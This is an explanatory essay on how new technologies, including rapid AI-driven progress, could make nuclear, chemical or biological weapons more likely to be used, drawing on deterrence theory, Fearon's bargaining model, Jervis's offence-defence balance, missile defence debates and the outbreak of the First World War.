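# How advanced technologies could make weapons of mass destruction more likely to be used

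## What it means for a weapon to become more likely to be used

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with any future weapon able to kill on a comparable scale. New technology can make these weapons more destructive, as the hydrogen bomb did in the 1950s. Even if the weapons themselves stay the same, it can also change the circumstances of the people who control them in ways that make someone more likely to order their use. For example, a government whose satellites can find a rival's hidden missile launchers may begin to think about destroying them.

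### Probability and damage

Expected harm puts both changes on one scale. It is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage the event would cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening in any given year and would kill 10 million people.

| | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 10 million | 100,000 |
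| Weapons ten times as destructive | 1% | 100 million | 1 million |
| War ten times as likely | 10% | 10 million | 1 million |

The two increases have the same effect on the average, but they may differ in other ways that matter. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction will consider one war that kills billions worse than many smaller wars with the same total deaths. Small yearly probabilities also add up over time, as the Harvard nuclear-policy scholar Matthew Bunn points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026). A yearly chance of one in a thousand comes to about 9.5% over a century, and a yearly chance of one in a hundred comes to about 63%.

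Damage and probability also affect each other. A more destructive weapon may frighten everyone into restraint, which lowers the probability that it is used. Reducing the damage can also make war more likely. If a missile shield halved the deaths in the example but tripled the chance of war, expected deaths would rise from 100,000 to 150,000 a year.

Risk analysts sometimes use more than two factors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which the first two terms together roughly correspond to probability. Separating probability from consequence is enough to show why one technology can matter in quite different ways. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI, compared swarms of autonomous weapons with the use of AI in and around nuclear forces. They doubted that swarms would cause a global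 catastrophe (which they defined as a million deaths or more across several regions) in the near term, because production limits and costs make swarms uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. They were more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces, which could make escalation more likely without making the explosions any larger.

The probability term also deserves attention because it probably starts low. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) considers a period in which AI automates research and military technology changes very fast. Knowing nothing else, one might guess that such an upheaval is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Even so, the expected risk would rise. If the risk started at 1% a year, an even chance of 0.1% or 10% would average about 5%.

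### The record since 1914

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although ten states have built them.

Chemical weapons have been used more often. Both sides used gas on a large scale in the First World War, killing roughly 90,000 soldiers, a small share of the total dead. Italy later used chemical weapons in Ethiopia in the 1930s, as did Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and the Syrian government during the civil war of the 2010s. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent in Ukraine.

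The record of biological weapons use is closer to that of nuclear weapons. German agents infected horses and mules in the First World War, and Japan spread plague and other diseases in China in the 1930s and 1940s. Historians still dispute how many people died in the Japanese attacks. No state is confirmed to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1945. The best-known later attacks were small. A sect in Oregon infected about 750 people with salmonella in 1984, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

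There are three standard explanations for this restraint, and each fits the record only in part. The first is deterrence, which prevents an attack by making the attacker expect a response whose harm would outweigh the gains. Most users of gas after 1918 chose victims who could not respond in kind, and the European powers kept their large stocks of gas off the battlefield in the Second World War. But in the First World War, armies on the Western Front gassed each other for years. Deterrence also poorly explains why nuclear-armed states accepted stalemate or defeat in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan against opponents without nuclear weapons, though worry about those opponents' allies may be part of the reason.

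Limited military usefulness partly explains why governments have not used these weapons more often. Gas drifts with the wind, masks reduce its effect, and contaminated ground slows the attacker's own troops. A pathogen takes days to work and may spread back to the attacker's country. A nuclear weapon destroys what a government wanted to capture, and scattered guerrillas offer few targets for one. The remaining explanation is norms, the sense that decent or even merely respectable governments do not use such weapons.

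It matters which explanation is right, because a technology that undermines one may not affect the others. A missile shield weakens deterrence but doesn't make a bomb more useful against guerrillas. A more precise, less contaminating bomb is more useful against them but leaves deterrence largely intact.

Luck may also explain why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. If the chance of use had been 1% in every year since then, the chance of reaching 2026 without any would be about 44%, so the lack of use is hardly evidence against a 1% yearly risk. At 3% a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without any use would be below 9%. The record is therefore decent evidence that the yearly risk was not very high, but it doesn't show much about how low it was.

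### Deterrence and its vocabulary

A first strike is an attack made before the other side has used its weapons of mass destruction. Deterrence between nuclear-armed states depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. If both sides have this capability, whichever strikes first loses its own cities too. A government that hoped to escape retaliation would therefore adopt a counterforce strategy, aiming at the opponent's weapons and command systems instead of its cities.

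Two motives for striking first, pre-emption and prevention, are easy to confuse. In a pre-emptive attack, a leader believes the other side is about to strike and tries to strike before it does. In a preventive attack, a leader expects the other side to become more dangerous later and prefers to fight now, even though no strike is imminent. Israel's air strikes at the start of the 1967 war are the usual example of pre-emption, and its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the usual example of prevention.

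Bunn lists further motives for using nuclear weapons first, such as saving a state or regime from destruction, securing an important victory, coercing an adversary, or firing weapons before the enemy can destroy them. He thinks deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, but he also describes cases where deterrence is weak. A leader might expect to gain from attacking a non-nuclear state that has no nuclear ally, as Japan was in 1945, or a rival whose forces look vulnerable enough to destroy. A leader might also expect to gain from a limited strike if they believe the enemy will not dare to answer it in full.

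### The claim about rapid technological progress

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies the distinction between probability and damage to AI. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Some of that progress would add to humanity's destructive power, through engineered pathogens, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals and atomic-scale manufacturing. The paper also describes two ways the same progress could make it more likely that somebody uses destructive technologies.

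The security dilemma is one way a weapon could become more likely to be used, and missile defence illustrates it. A nuclear-armed state with a truly effective shield could launch a first strike without fearing retaliation, even if the strike missed some of the enemy's weapons. A leading power that expected others to acquire such shields might also feel pressure to strike before it lost its advantage.

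The other channel is "Thucydides' Trap", in which a leading power that sees a rival about to overtake it may go to war while it is still ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to the United States and China, and add that the country falling hopelessly behind might also decide to act while it could.

The missile-defence example runs together three ideas that are better kept apart.

In the strict sense, a security dilemma arises when the measures one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, State A might build a missile shield because it fears missiles. State B, which relied on its own missiles to deter A from attacking, is then less safe. This alone gives neither state a reason to attack, and B may simply build more missiles.

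A first-strike advantage is more specific, and it depends on numbers. Suppose B has 200 warheads and A has a shield that can stop 20. The shield is almost useless against a full attack, since 180 warheads would get through. But if A first destroys 180 of them on the ground, the shield can stop the rest. The shield therefore protects A much better if A strikes first. B can work this out too, so it has a reason to fire early in any crisis.

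In another example, a leading power strikes because other countries will have shields in a few years. This is a preventive attack, which requires no first-strike advantage in the sense just given, only the expectation that waiting will make things worse. The example therefore has more in common with Thucydides' Trap than with the security dilemma, under which it appears.

The remedies also differ. Putting more submarines to sea would make B much less vulnerable to a first strike but might do nothing to reassure a leader who fears decline. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) lists first-strike or offensive advantages as one of several distinct sources of war, but finds that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can make bargaining break down in each. If he is right, very fast technological change could trigger several of these mechanisms at once.

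### Why there is usually a better deal than war

All of these ideas give reasons why attacking might look attractive. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such reasons are not enough to explain a war. Because fighting destroys lives and resources, both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war eventually produces. An explanation of war therefore also has to show why they did not reach that agreement.

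In a simple formal version of the argument, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as a territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war causes losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, measured in the same units as the prize. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A peaceful split that gives A a share *x* leaves B with 1 − *x*. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer the split to war whenever *x* lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

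If *p* = 0.6 and war has a cost of 0.1 for each side, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5. B will accept any split that leaves it more than 0.3, so A's share must be below 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, and this interval is called the bargaining range.

The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so weapons of mass destruction, by making war more ruinous, increase the number of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. A technology that lowers one side's cost narrows the range but does not close it by itself. If a shield cut A's cost to 0.02, the range would run from 0.58 to 0.7. B would have to accept a worse deal, but both sides would still prefer some deals to war. So the fact that a weapon makes attacking less costly, or that a state is about to be overtaken, is not enough by itself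 to expect war.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, leaders do not seek risk (he allows that Hitler may have), and the disputed issue can be divided. He gives three reasons rational governments could still fail to reach a deal within the range. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to lie about it. They may face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep to the deal, for example because it will be much stronger later. Or the issue may be indivisible, like the question of who sits on a throne. He finds this last explanation the least convincing, because states can usually make side-payments or link one issue to another. He also sets aside two explanations that he considers important but outside his puzzle: irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while other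 people suffer the losses.

Cotton-Barratt builds on this list and sorts the dangers of rapid AI progress into two groups. "Fundamental instability" means that no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in maintaining. This might happen if countries could no longer keep second-strike capabilities, or if one country was about to outmatch all the others and had no way to commit to not dominating them. "Failure to navigate" means that such an arrangement exists but leaders miss it. They may misread the situation and demand too much, or the only workable deal may be so strange and complicated that nobody trusts it in time. He thinks failure to navigate is probably easier to reduce, since better analysis and early agreements on sharing power would help.

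The groups overlap. Cotton-Barratt classes the rational causes of war, including private information, as instability. But on Fearon's account, when information is private, a deal that both sides would prefer to war still exists and they fail to find it, which sounds much more like a failure to navigate. The distinction works best for commitment problems, where even a perfectly informed and calm leader might see no way to avoid war.

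The bargaining model also covers only governments that choose war, so it explains little about a false alarm, an unauthorised launch or a nerve agent attack by a sect.

### How likely experts think catastrophe is

Any claim that technology raises the probability of use needs a baseline. For large nuclear wars, the fullest source is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The main question was how likely it was that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The specialists and superforecasters also estimated the chance of a deliberate non-test detonation by 2030.

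| Event | Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| | Public | 10% | 1–35% |
| Deliberate detonation by 2030 | Experts | 1% | 0.1–10% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.1–2% |

A 5% probability by 2045 is about 0.25% a year if spread evenly over the period, and a 1% probability is about 0.05% a year. The disagreement within each group is larger than the gap between the groups' medians. Respondents with low forecasts cited deterrence and the absence of nuclear use since 1945. Those with high forecasts cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, weaker arms control and new military technology.

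Estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons will be used depend heavily on how the event is defined. In a 2005 survey, one of the earlier surveys collected by Williams and colleagues, 79 security specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack of any size within ten years at 20%. No attack occurred, but that doesn't prove they were wrong. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2100. The median estimate was 8% among domain experts and 4% among superforecasters.

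The danger also varies over time, which an average over decades doesn't show. Bunn cites Kennedy's guess of a one in three chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a 2022 US estimate of a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. If figures like these are even roughly right, most of the risk is concentrated in a few weeks of crisis. A technology that makes such crises more common or harder to end without nuclear use could then matter more than its effect in peacetime suggests.

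The baseline for biological weapons is less certain. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Both figures use the same death threshold, so the fivefold rise is purely a judgement about likelihood. However, "human-caused" appears to include laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

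Forecasters disagree widely about the most extreme outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of the 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that biorisk experts gave a median probability of 3%, and superforecasters 0.8%, that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. For human extinction from the same cause, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. Neither group has much history to work from. The nearest precedent for a large human-caused epidemic may be the 1977 influenza, which some virologists trace to a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but it was not intended as an attack.

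## The security dilemma and weapons that favour attack

The security dilemma is much worse in some times and places than in others. Canada and the United States both keep armed forces, and neither government worries much about the other's. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether a neighbour can tell forces for attacking from forces for defending.

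Jervis illustrates the dilemma with the Royal Navy before 1914. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do this could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a large navy, Britain's foreign secretary told the king that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the foreign secretary was half right, because Germany did build the ships to use against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own navy could already cut off German trade.

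### How it differs from aggression and from an arms race

In a pure security dilemma, every government would be content to keep what it has, whereas in a case of aggression at least one wants something that belongs to another. The difference matters because concessions may calm a frightened government but can encourage a greedy one. In the 1930s Britain and France took seriously the possibility that Germany was merely insecure, and they avoided provoking it. Jervis points out that this would have worked well if Germany had accepted its borders. Real cases often involve both fear and aggression, as the Anglo-German naval rivalry did.

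An arms race is a pattern of spending that can result from fear, but also from plans for conquest or pressure from armed services and weapons manufacturers. A security dilemma can exist without an arms race. The Royal Navy, for example, threatened German trade for years before Germany began building a fleet to match it.

### Jervis's four worlds

Attack can have an advantage in cost or in timing. It has the cost advantage if a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. It has the timing advantage if, with the forces both sides already have, attacking is better than waiting.

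The cost of defence relative to attack mainly affects arms races. Suppose defence is cheap enough that each side can restore its safety by adding half of what the other side just added. An increase of 100 leads to a response of 50, then 25, and the build-up levels off at about 200 in total. If each side has to add more than the other did, the increases keep growing and the build-up does not stop on its own. The advantage of moving first matters most in a crisis. When that advantage is large, a government cannot make itself safe without threatening its opponent.

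Jervis's other variable is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Forts and fixed guns are recognisably defensive because they cannot cross a border. Russia's broad railway gauge was also defensive, because it made an invading army harder to supply. When the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, a state planning an attack gives warning by what it buys, and treaties can ban the weapons most useful for attack.

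But it is often hard to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because its army needed protection from Israeli aircraft. Hitler's forts in the west would have helped him threaten countries in the east. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, notes that "offensive realists", who expect states to seek power whenever they can, see little hope of states signalling peaceful intentions by choosing defensive weapons, because aggressors have an incentive to look peaceful too.

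The two variables together give four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look the same** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | A security dilemma exists, but states can usually find policies that leave each other reasonably safe. |
| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly safe. |

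Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right corner, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies can do both. He also gives a nuclear version of each world. In the most dangerous one, both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. In the safest, both rely on submarines that nobody can find, and neither takes the idea of a limited nuclear war seriously. If navies learned to find the submarines, the world would move to the bottom left. A government could still show restraint by not building submarine-hunting forces, but it would be strongly tempted to build them.

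### Why nuclear weapons count as defensive

A world full of nuclear weapons could be "doubly safe", even though cities are very hard to protect from them, because whether these weapons favour attack depends on what the attacker is trying to do. They give an enormous advantage to an attacker who wants to destroy a country. If the attacker wants to conquer the country, or force it to give up something vital, they help the defender, who can destroy the attacker in return.

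Jervis therefore treats secure nuclear forces as equivalent to a strong defence. Both sides can have a second-strike capability at the same time, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. The capability is also fairly cheap. He estimated that the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack. A state can offset a rival's efforts to gain a first-strike capability by spending much less on protecting its own weapons.

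The argument only works while the weapons can survive an attack and the threat of mutual destruction is believable. That threat is believable when a state's survival is at stake, but less so over a distant ally or a disputed mountain ridge. India and Pakistan fought a small war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

This classification oddly implies that if the ability to destroy the other side's cities is defensive, the ability to protect one's own is offensive, because it could free a government to attack.

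### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down incoming warheads. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, came to think that defending cities this way was a mistake, because the other side could add warheads more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors. Both sides would end up with larger arsenals and be no safer. When he made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin reportedly found it absurd that defending one's people could be the problem.

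Five years later both countries signed the ABM Treaty, which banned nationwide defences but allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. A later protocol cut this to one site. Jervis notes that some arms controllers opposed ABMs around cities but favoured them around missile fields. A defended missile field helps a state retaliate, while a defended city might help it escape retaliation. The Soviet Union nevertheless chose to defend Moscow.

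President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left the following June. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against small attacks by hostile states such as North Korea. The system that followed has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. An attack of even moderate size would overwhelm it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

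Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is far more ambitious. Its most important new part would be interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles in the first few minutes after launch. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that about $720 billion of this would pay for 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at almost the same time.

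These figures imply a cost of $72 billion for each missile engaged, whereas an additional missile with its silo might cost the attacker a few hundred million dollars. If the number of satellites had to rise in proportion to the number of missiles, the defender would have to spend over a hundred times as much as the attacker. The comparison is crude, since other layers of the defence would be cheaper. Still, the CBO concluded that even the full system could not entirely stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

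It is unclear how much of this will be built. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates that it will cost $185 billion and says the CBO did not price his design. The Space Force has signed prototype agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with twelve companies. However, MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that Guetlein will not produce orbital interceptors if they are unaffordable, and that completion has slipped to 2035. Most of the $17.9 billion requested for 2027 depends on a separate spending bill. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end without additional money.

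The programme's aims now sound narrower than a shield over the whole country, judging by the headline of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack tries to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Defending against one makes retaliation more certain, so it is closer to defending a missile field than a city. But Russia and China cannot easily tell how far the same network of satellites and sensors might later expand, which is an example of Jervis's problem of telling offence from defence.

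### Have American defences driven Russian and Chinese arms?

Russia and China have both objected to American missile defences while building up their own nuclear forces. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a manoeuvring glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. China has tested a glider that partly orbits the Earth, and in 2021 analysts found that it was building more than 300 missile silos. In May 2025 the two governments jointly called Golden Dome, the American plan for a missile defence system, deeply destabilising.

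The design of the Russian weapons supports Putin's explanation. An ordinary missile can destroy an undefended city, so a torpedo that crosses an ocean underwater makes much more sense if the builder is worried about interceptors. Soviet engineers were working on gliders in the 1980s, when President Reagan was promoting an earlier plan for defences in space. China's case is plausible because in the early 2000s it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, so even a few dozen interceptors might have mattered after an American first strike.

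The timing fits less well. In 2001 Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia did abandon a treaty banning land-based missiles with multiple warheads the day after the withdrawal took effect, but it had agreed to further cuts in its arsenal three weeks earlier, and it agreed to more in 2010. China's large expansion began almost two decades after the ABM Treaty ended. China had other reasons to expand, including rivalry over Taiwan, more accurate American weapons, and perhaps a belief that a great power should have a large arsenal. Both countries are also developing their own missile defences.

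American defences therefore seem to have influenced the kinds of weapons Russia built more than the number it kept. For China they were probably one cause among several, though it's hard to say how important they were without access to Chinese records. A justification can also act as a cause, because a general who wants a new missile for prestige can get the money more easily if the Americans are building missile defences.

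Future technology could make the fear of a first strike better founded. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the worry that advanced AI might design a leak-proof missile defence. They cite Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligent system could overcome the available countermeasures. But they add that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis even if that fear were unfounded.

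### Defining the offence-defence balance

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs forces costing $3 million to take territory defended by forces costing $1 million, the balance is 3:1. The paper treats the advantage of moving first as a separate matter. This is a useful change to Jervis's scheme, because a weapon can be expensive to overcome and still give an advantage to whoever fires first.

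Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the 3:1 figure depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that an attack either succeeds or fails, although a cyberattack might disable a tenth of a power grid. The second is that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending, so that an attacker spending $6 million would have just enough to beat a defender spending $2 million.

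They replace the single ratio with a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. To find the balance, one chooses a level of success, works out the smallest *A* that achieves it against a given *D*, and divides *D* by that *A*. A higher number means an easier attack. Each objective, form of fighting and pair of opponents therefore has its own balance, which can change as spending grows, so no single balance describes an entire era.

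### How an advantage for attack could lead to use

Weapons that favour attack could make war more likely in several ways. The simplest is that leaders expect a quick victory. A short war does less damage to the winner, which leaves fewer peaceful settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

If moving first brings an advantage, even a government that wants peace may attack once it thinks war is coming. Jervis compares such a government to a police officer in a dark alley facing someone who seems to be holding a weapon.

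Weapons that favour attack can also raise the risk of war by encouraging secrecy. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, one of the theory's main defenders, argues that governments hide their plans more carefully when a surprise attack could be decisive. Their opponents, and sometimes their own officials, then misjudge how others will react to a particular step. Arms racing adds to the danger because a state cannot wait for clear evidence of a rival's build-up if a war might end before its factories can respond. Leaders who expect frequent wars also become quicker to interpret ambiguous behaviour as hostile.

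All of these can lead to war, but most wars involve no weapons of mass destruction. War most clearly risks their use when a nuclear-armed state fears losing a conventional war. For much of the Cold War, NATO believed that Soviet tanks could overrun West Germany, so it planned to use nuclear weapons first if necessary. Pakistan has similarly developed short-range nuclear missiles to stop a sudden Indian advance. A new conventional weapon that makes invasion easier could therefore increase the chance of nuclear use without directly affecting any state's nuclear forces.

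Some theorists doubt that an advantage for attack is always bad. Fearon suggested in a 1997 draft that it makes the results of war more variable, so cautious leaders might be less willing to fight. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because keeping the peace then takes little arming. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack takes very heavy arming and any war is large. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars are smaller, quicker and cheaper.

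This finding is hard to apply to nuclear-armed states. A conventional war that ends quickly may do relatively little damage because the loser has no way to continue it. If the loser has nuclear weapons, a quick defeat may lead it to use them.

### What happens when both sides invest more

In two of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, when attacker and defender increase their investments together, the balance shifts first towards the attacker and later towards the defender.

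Their software example is the easiest to work through. Suppose a defender's computer systems contain *N* unknown flaws. The attacker searches for flaws to exploit and the defender searches for flaws to fix. One unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to end up with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. The first term is the number the attacker finds, and the fraction is the chance that the defender has not found any particular one of them. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

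| Effort by each side | Flaws known only to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. At high effort the defender has found nearly every flaw. The attacker needs only 2 units of effort to expect one usable flaw when the defender puts in 50, but needs 100 when the defender puts in 99.

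On a battlefield, too, a small army cannot cover a long border, so the attacker can concentrate on the gaps. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its 1940 attack to take advantage of this. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, which means 2 out of 8 or 20 out of 80. Doubling both sides' missiles therefore doubles the damage, and the defender never reaches full coverage, because interceptors would start to get in each other's way. This model concerns a warship, but the problem is worse for a city facing nuclear warheads, where even one getting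 through is a disaster.

### Drones, cyber operations and pathogens

Whether drones favour attack depends on the objective. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it very dangerous for troops and vehicles to cross open ground, which mostly helps the side holding territory. But drones also make it cheap to destroy valuable targets far behind the front. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by truck and hit long-range bombers at several air bases. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms to favour attackers at first. They consider it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders could eventually protect a target by filling the air around it with their own drones, since drones can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn.

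Any advantage that attackers have in cyber operations may be temporary, according to the software model. Many people assume they have one because they need only one way in, but defenders would gain if automated tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. They would gain sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. The model does not account for how slowly many organisations install fixes. Attackers also have reason to keep their methods secret, because revealing one gives the defender a chance to block it. That makes each side's strength hard to judge, and it may reward using a method before somebody else discovers the flaw.

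Biology may be the worst case. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses biotechnology as its example of a field that may greatly favour offence, so that even defenders with better AI models might struggle. An attacker needs one pathogen that spreads, while the defender may have to develop a vaccine and give it to millions of people.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their model suggests the type of defence matters. Vaccines usually protect against one disease, so a defender could add them for years without covering everything an attacker might make. Good masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases at once and could come much closer to full coverage. The advantage for attack mostly benefits those who want destruction for its own sake, including small groups, because a contagious disease is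 a poor tool for conquest.

### The outbreak of war in 1914

The First World War is the theory's most important test. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Germany promised to support Austria, which declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and by 4 August German troops were in Belgium.

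Van Evera blames much of this on a "cult of the offensive". European soldiers and politicians had watched Prussia win quick victories in 1866 and 1870 and expected attackers to win again. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, and the French army also planned to attack at once. In fact, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage. Jervis thinks that if governments had known this, both sides would have gone to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and neither would have needed to hurry.

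Both sides knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it foolish to attack a fleet in port. Jervis points out that at sea both sides began the war by preparing to defend themselves, although the same governments were in charge of the war on land.

A. J. P. Taylor's rival account puts more weight on mobilisation, arguing that the powers had tied themselves to railway timetables they could not safely interrupt. Germany's timetable was especially tight because its plan required an attack on the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days. Military leaders had kept this attack so secret that the German chancellor apparently learned of it only at the end of July. Taylor's account overlaps with Van Evera's, since a delay of a few days matters much less if defenders are safe in their trenches. Marc Trachtenberg objected that political leaders understood quite well that mobilisation meant war,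 and chose it anyway.

The other main rival explanation is German fear of Russian growth. Russia had adopted a programme to enlarge its army greatly by 1917, and France was financing railways that would bring Russian troops to the frontier faster. Germany's foreign minister later recalled that in the spring of 1914 the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged him to bring about a war while Germany could still win. On this account, the Germans took a large risk in July because they expected to be weaker later. Van Evera would reply that Russia's growth frightened Germans so much partly because they believed a stronger Russia could overrun them.

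Keir Lieber, a political scientist who has written several critiques of the theory, argues that German planners did not expect a short and easy war, and went ahead because they wanted to dominate Europe. Moltke had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be long and exhausting. Another reason for the offensive plans, according to Scott Sagan, was that France and Russia needed to be able to attack to help each other, because otherwise Germany could have defeated them one at a time.

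The belief in attack also doesn't explain well why the war began when it did. Europe's leaders held much the same military views during the crises of the preceding decade, and Jervis admits that his theory cannot easily explain why those crises ended peacefully. The belief seems to explain the rush of the last few days before the war fairly well, but it is less helpful in explaining Germany's decision in early July to back Austria, in which fear of Russia probably mattered more.

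### Can anyone measure the balance?

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), Van Evera examined Europe since 1789, the warring states of ancient China, and the United States. In each he found more war and more aggressive policies when conquest was easy or when leaders thought it was. He also concluded that conquest has rarely been easy in modern times, but that governments have often believed it was.

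The evidence is suggestive, but Van Evera had few cases and had to judge which periods favoured attack. His idea of the balance between attack and defence also includes geography, popular support for governments and the readiness of other countries to help a victim. Such a broad definition makes it less surprising that wars happen when the balance favours attack, and harder to say what a new weapon contributed.

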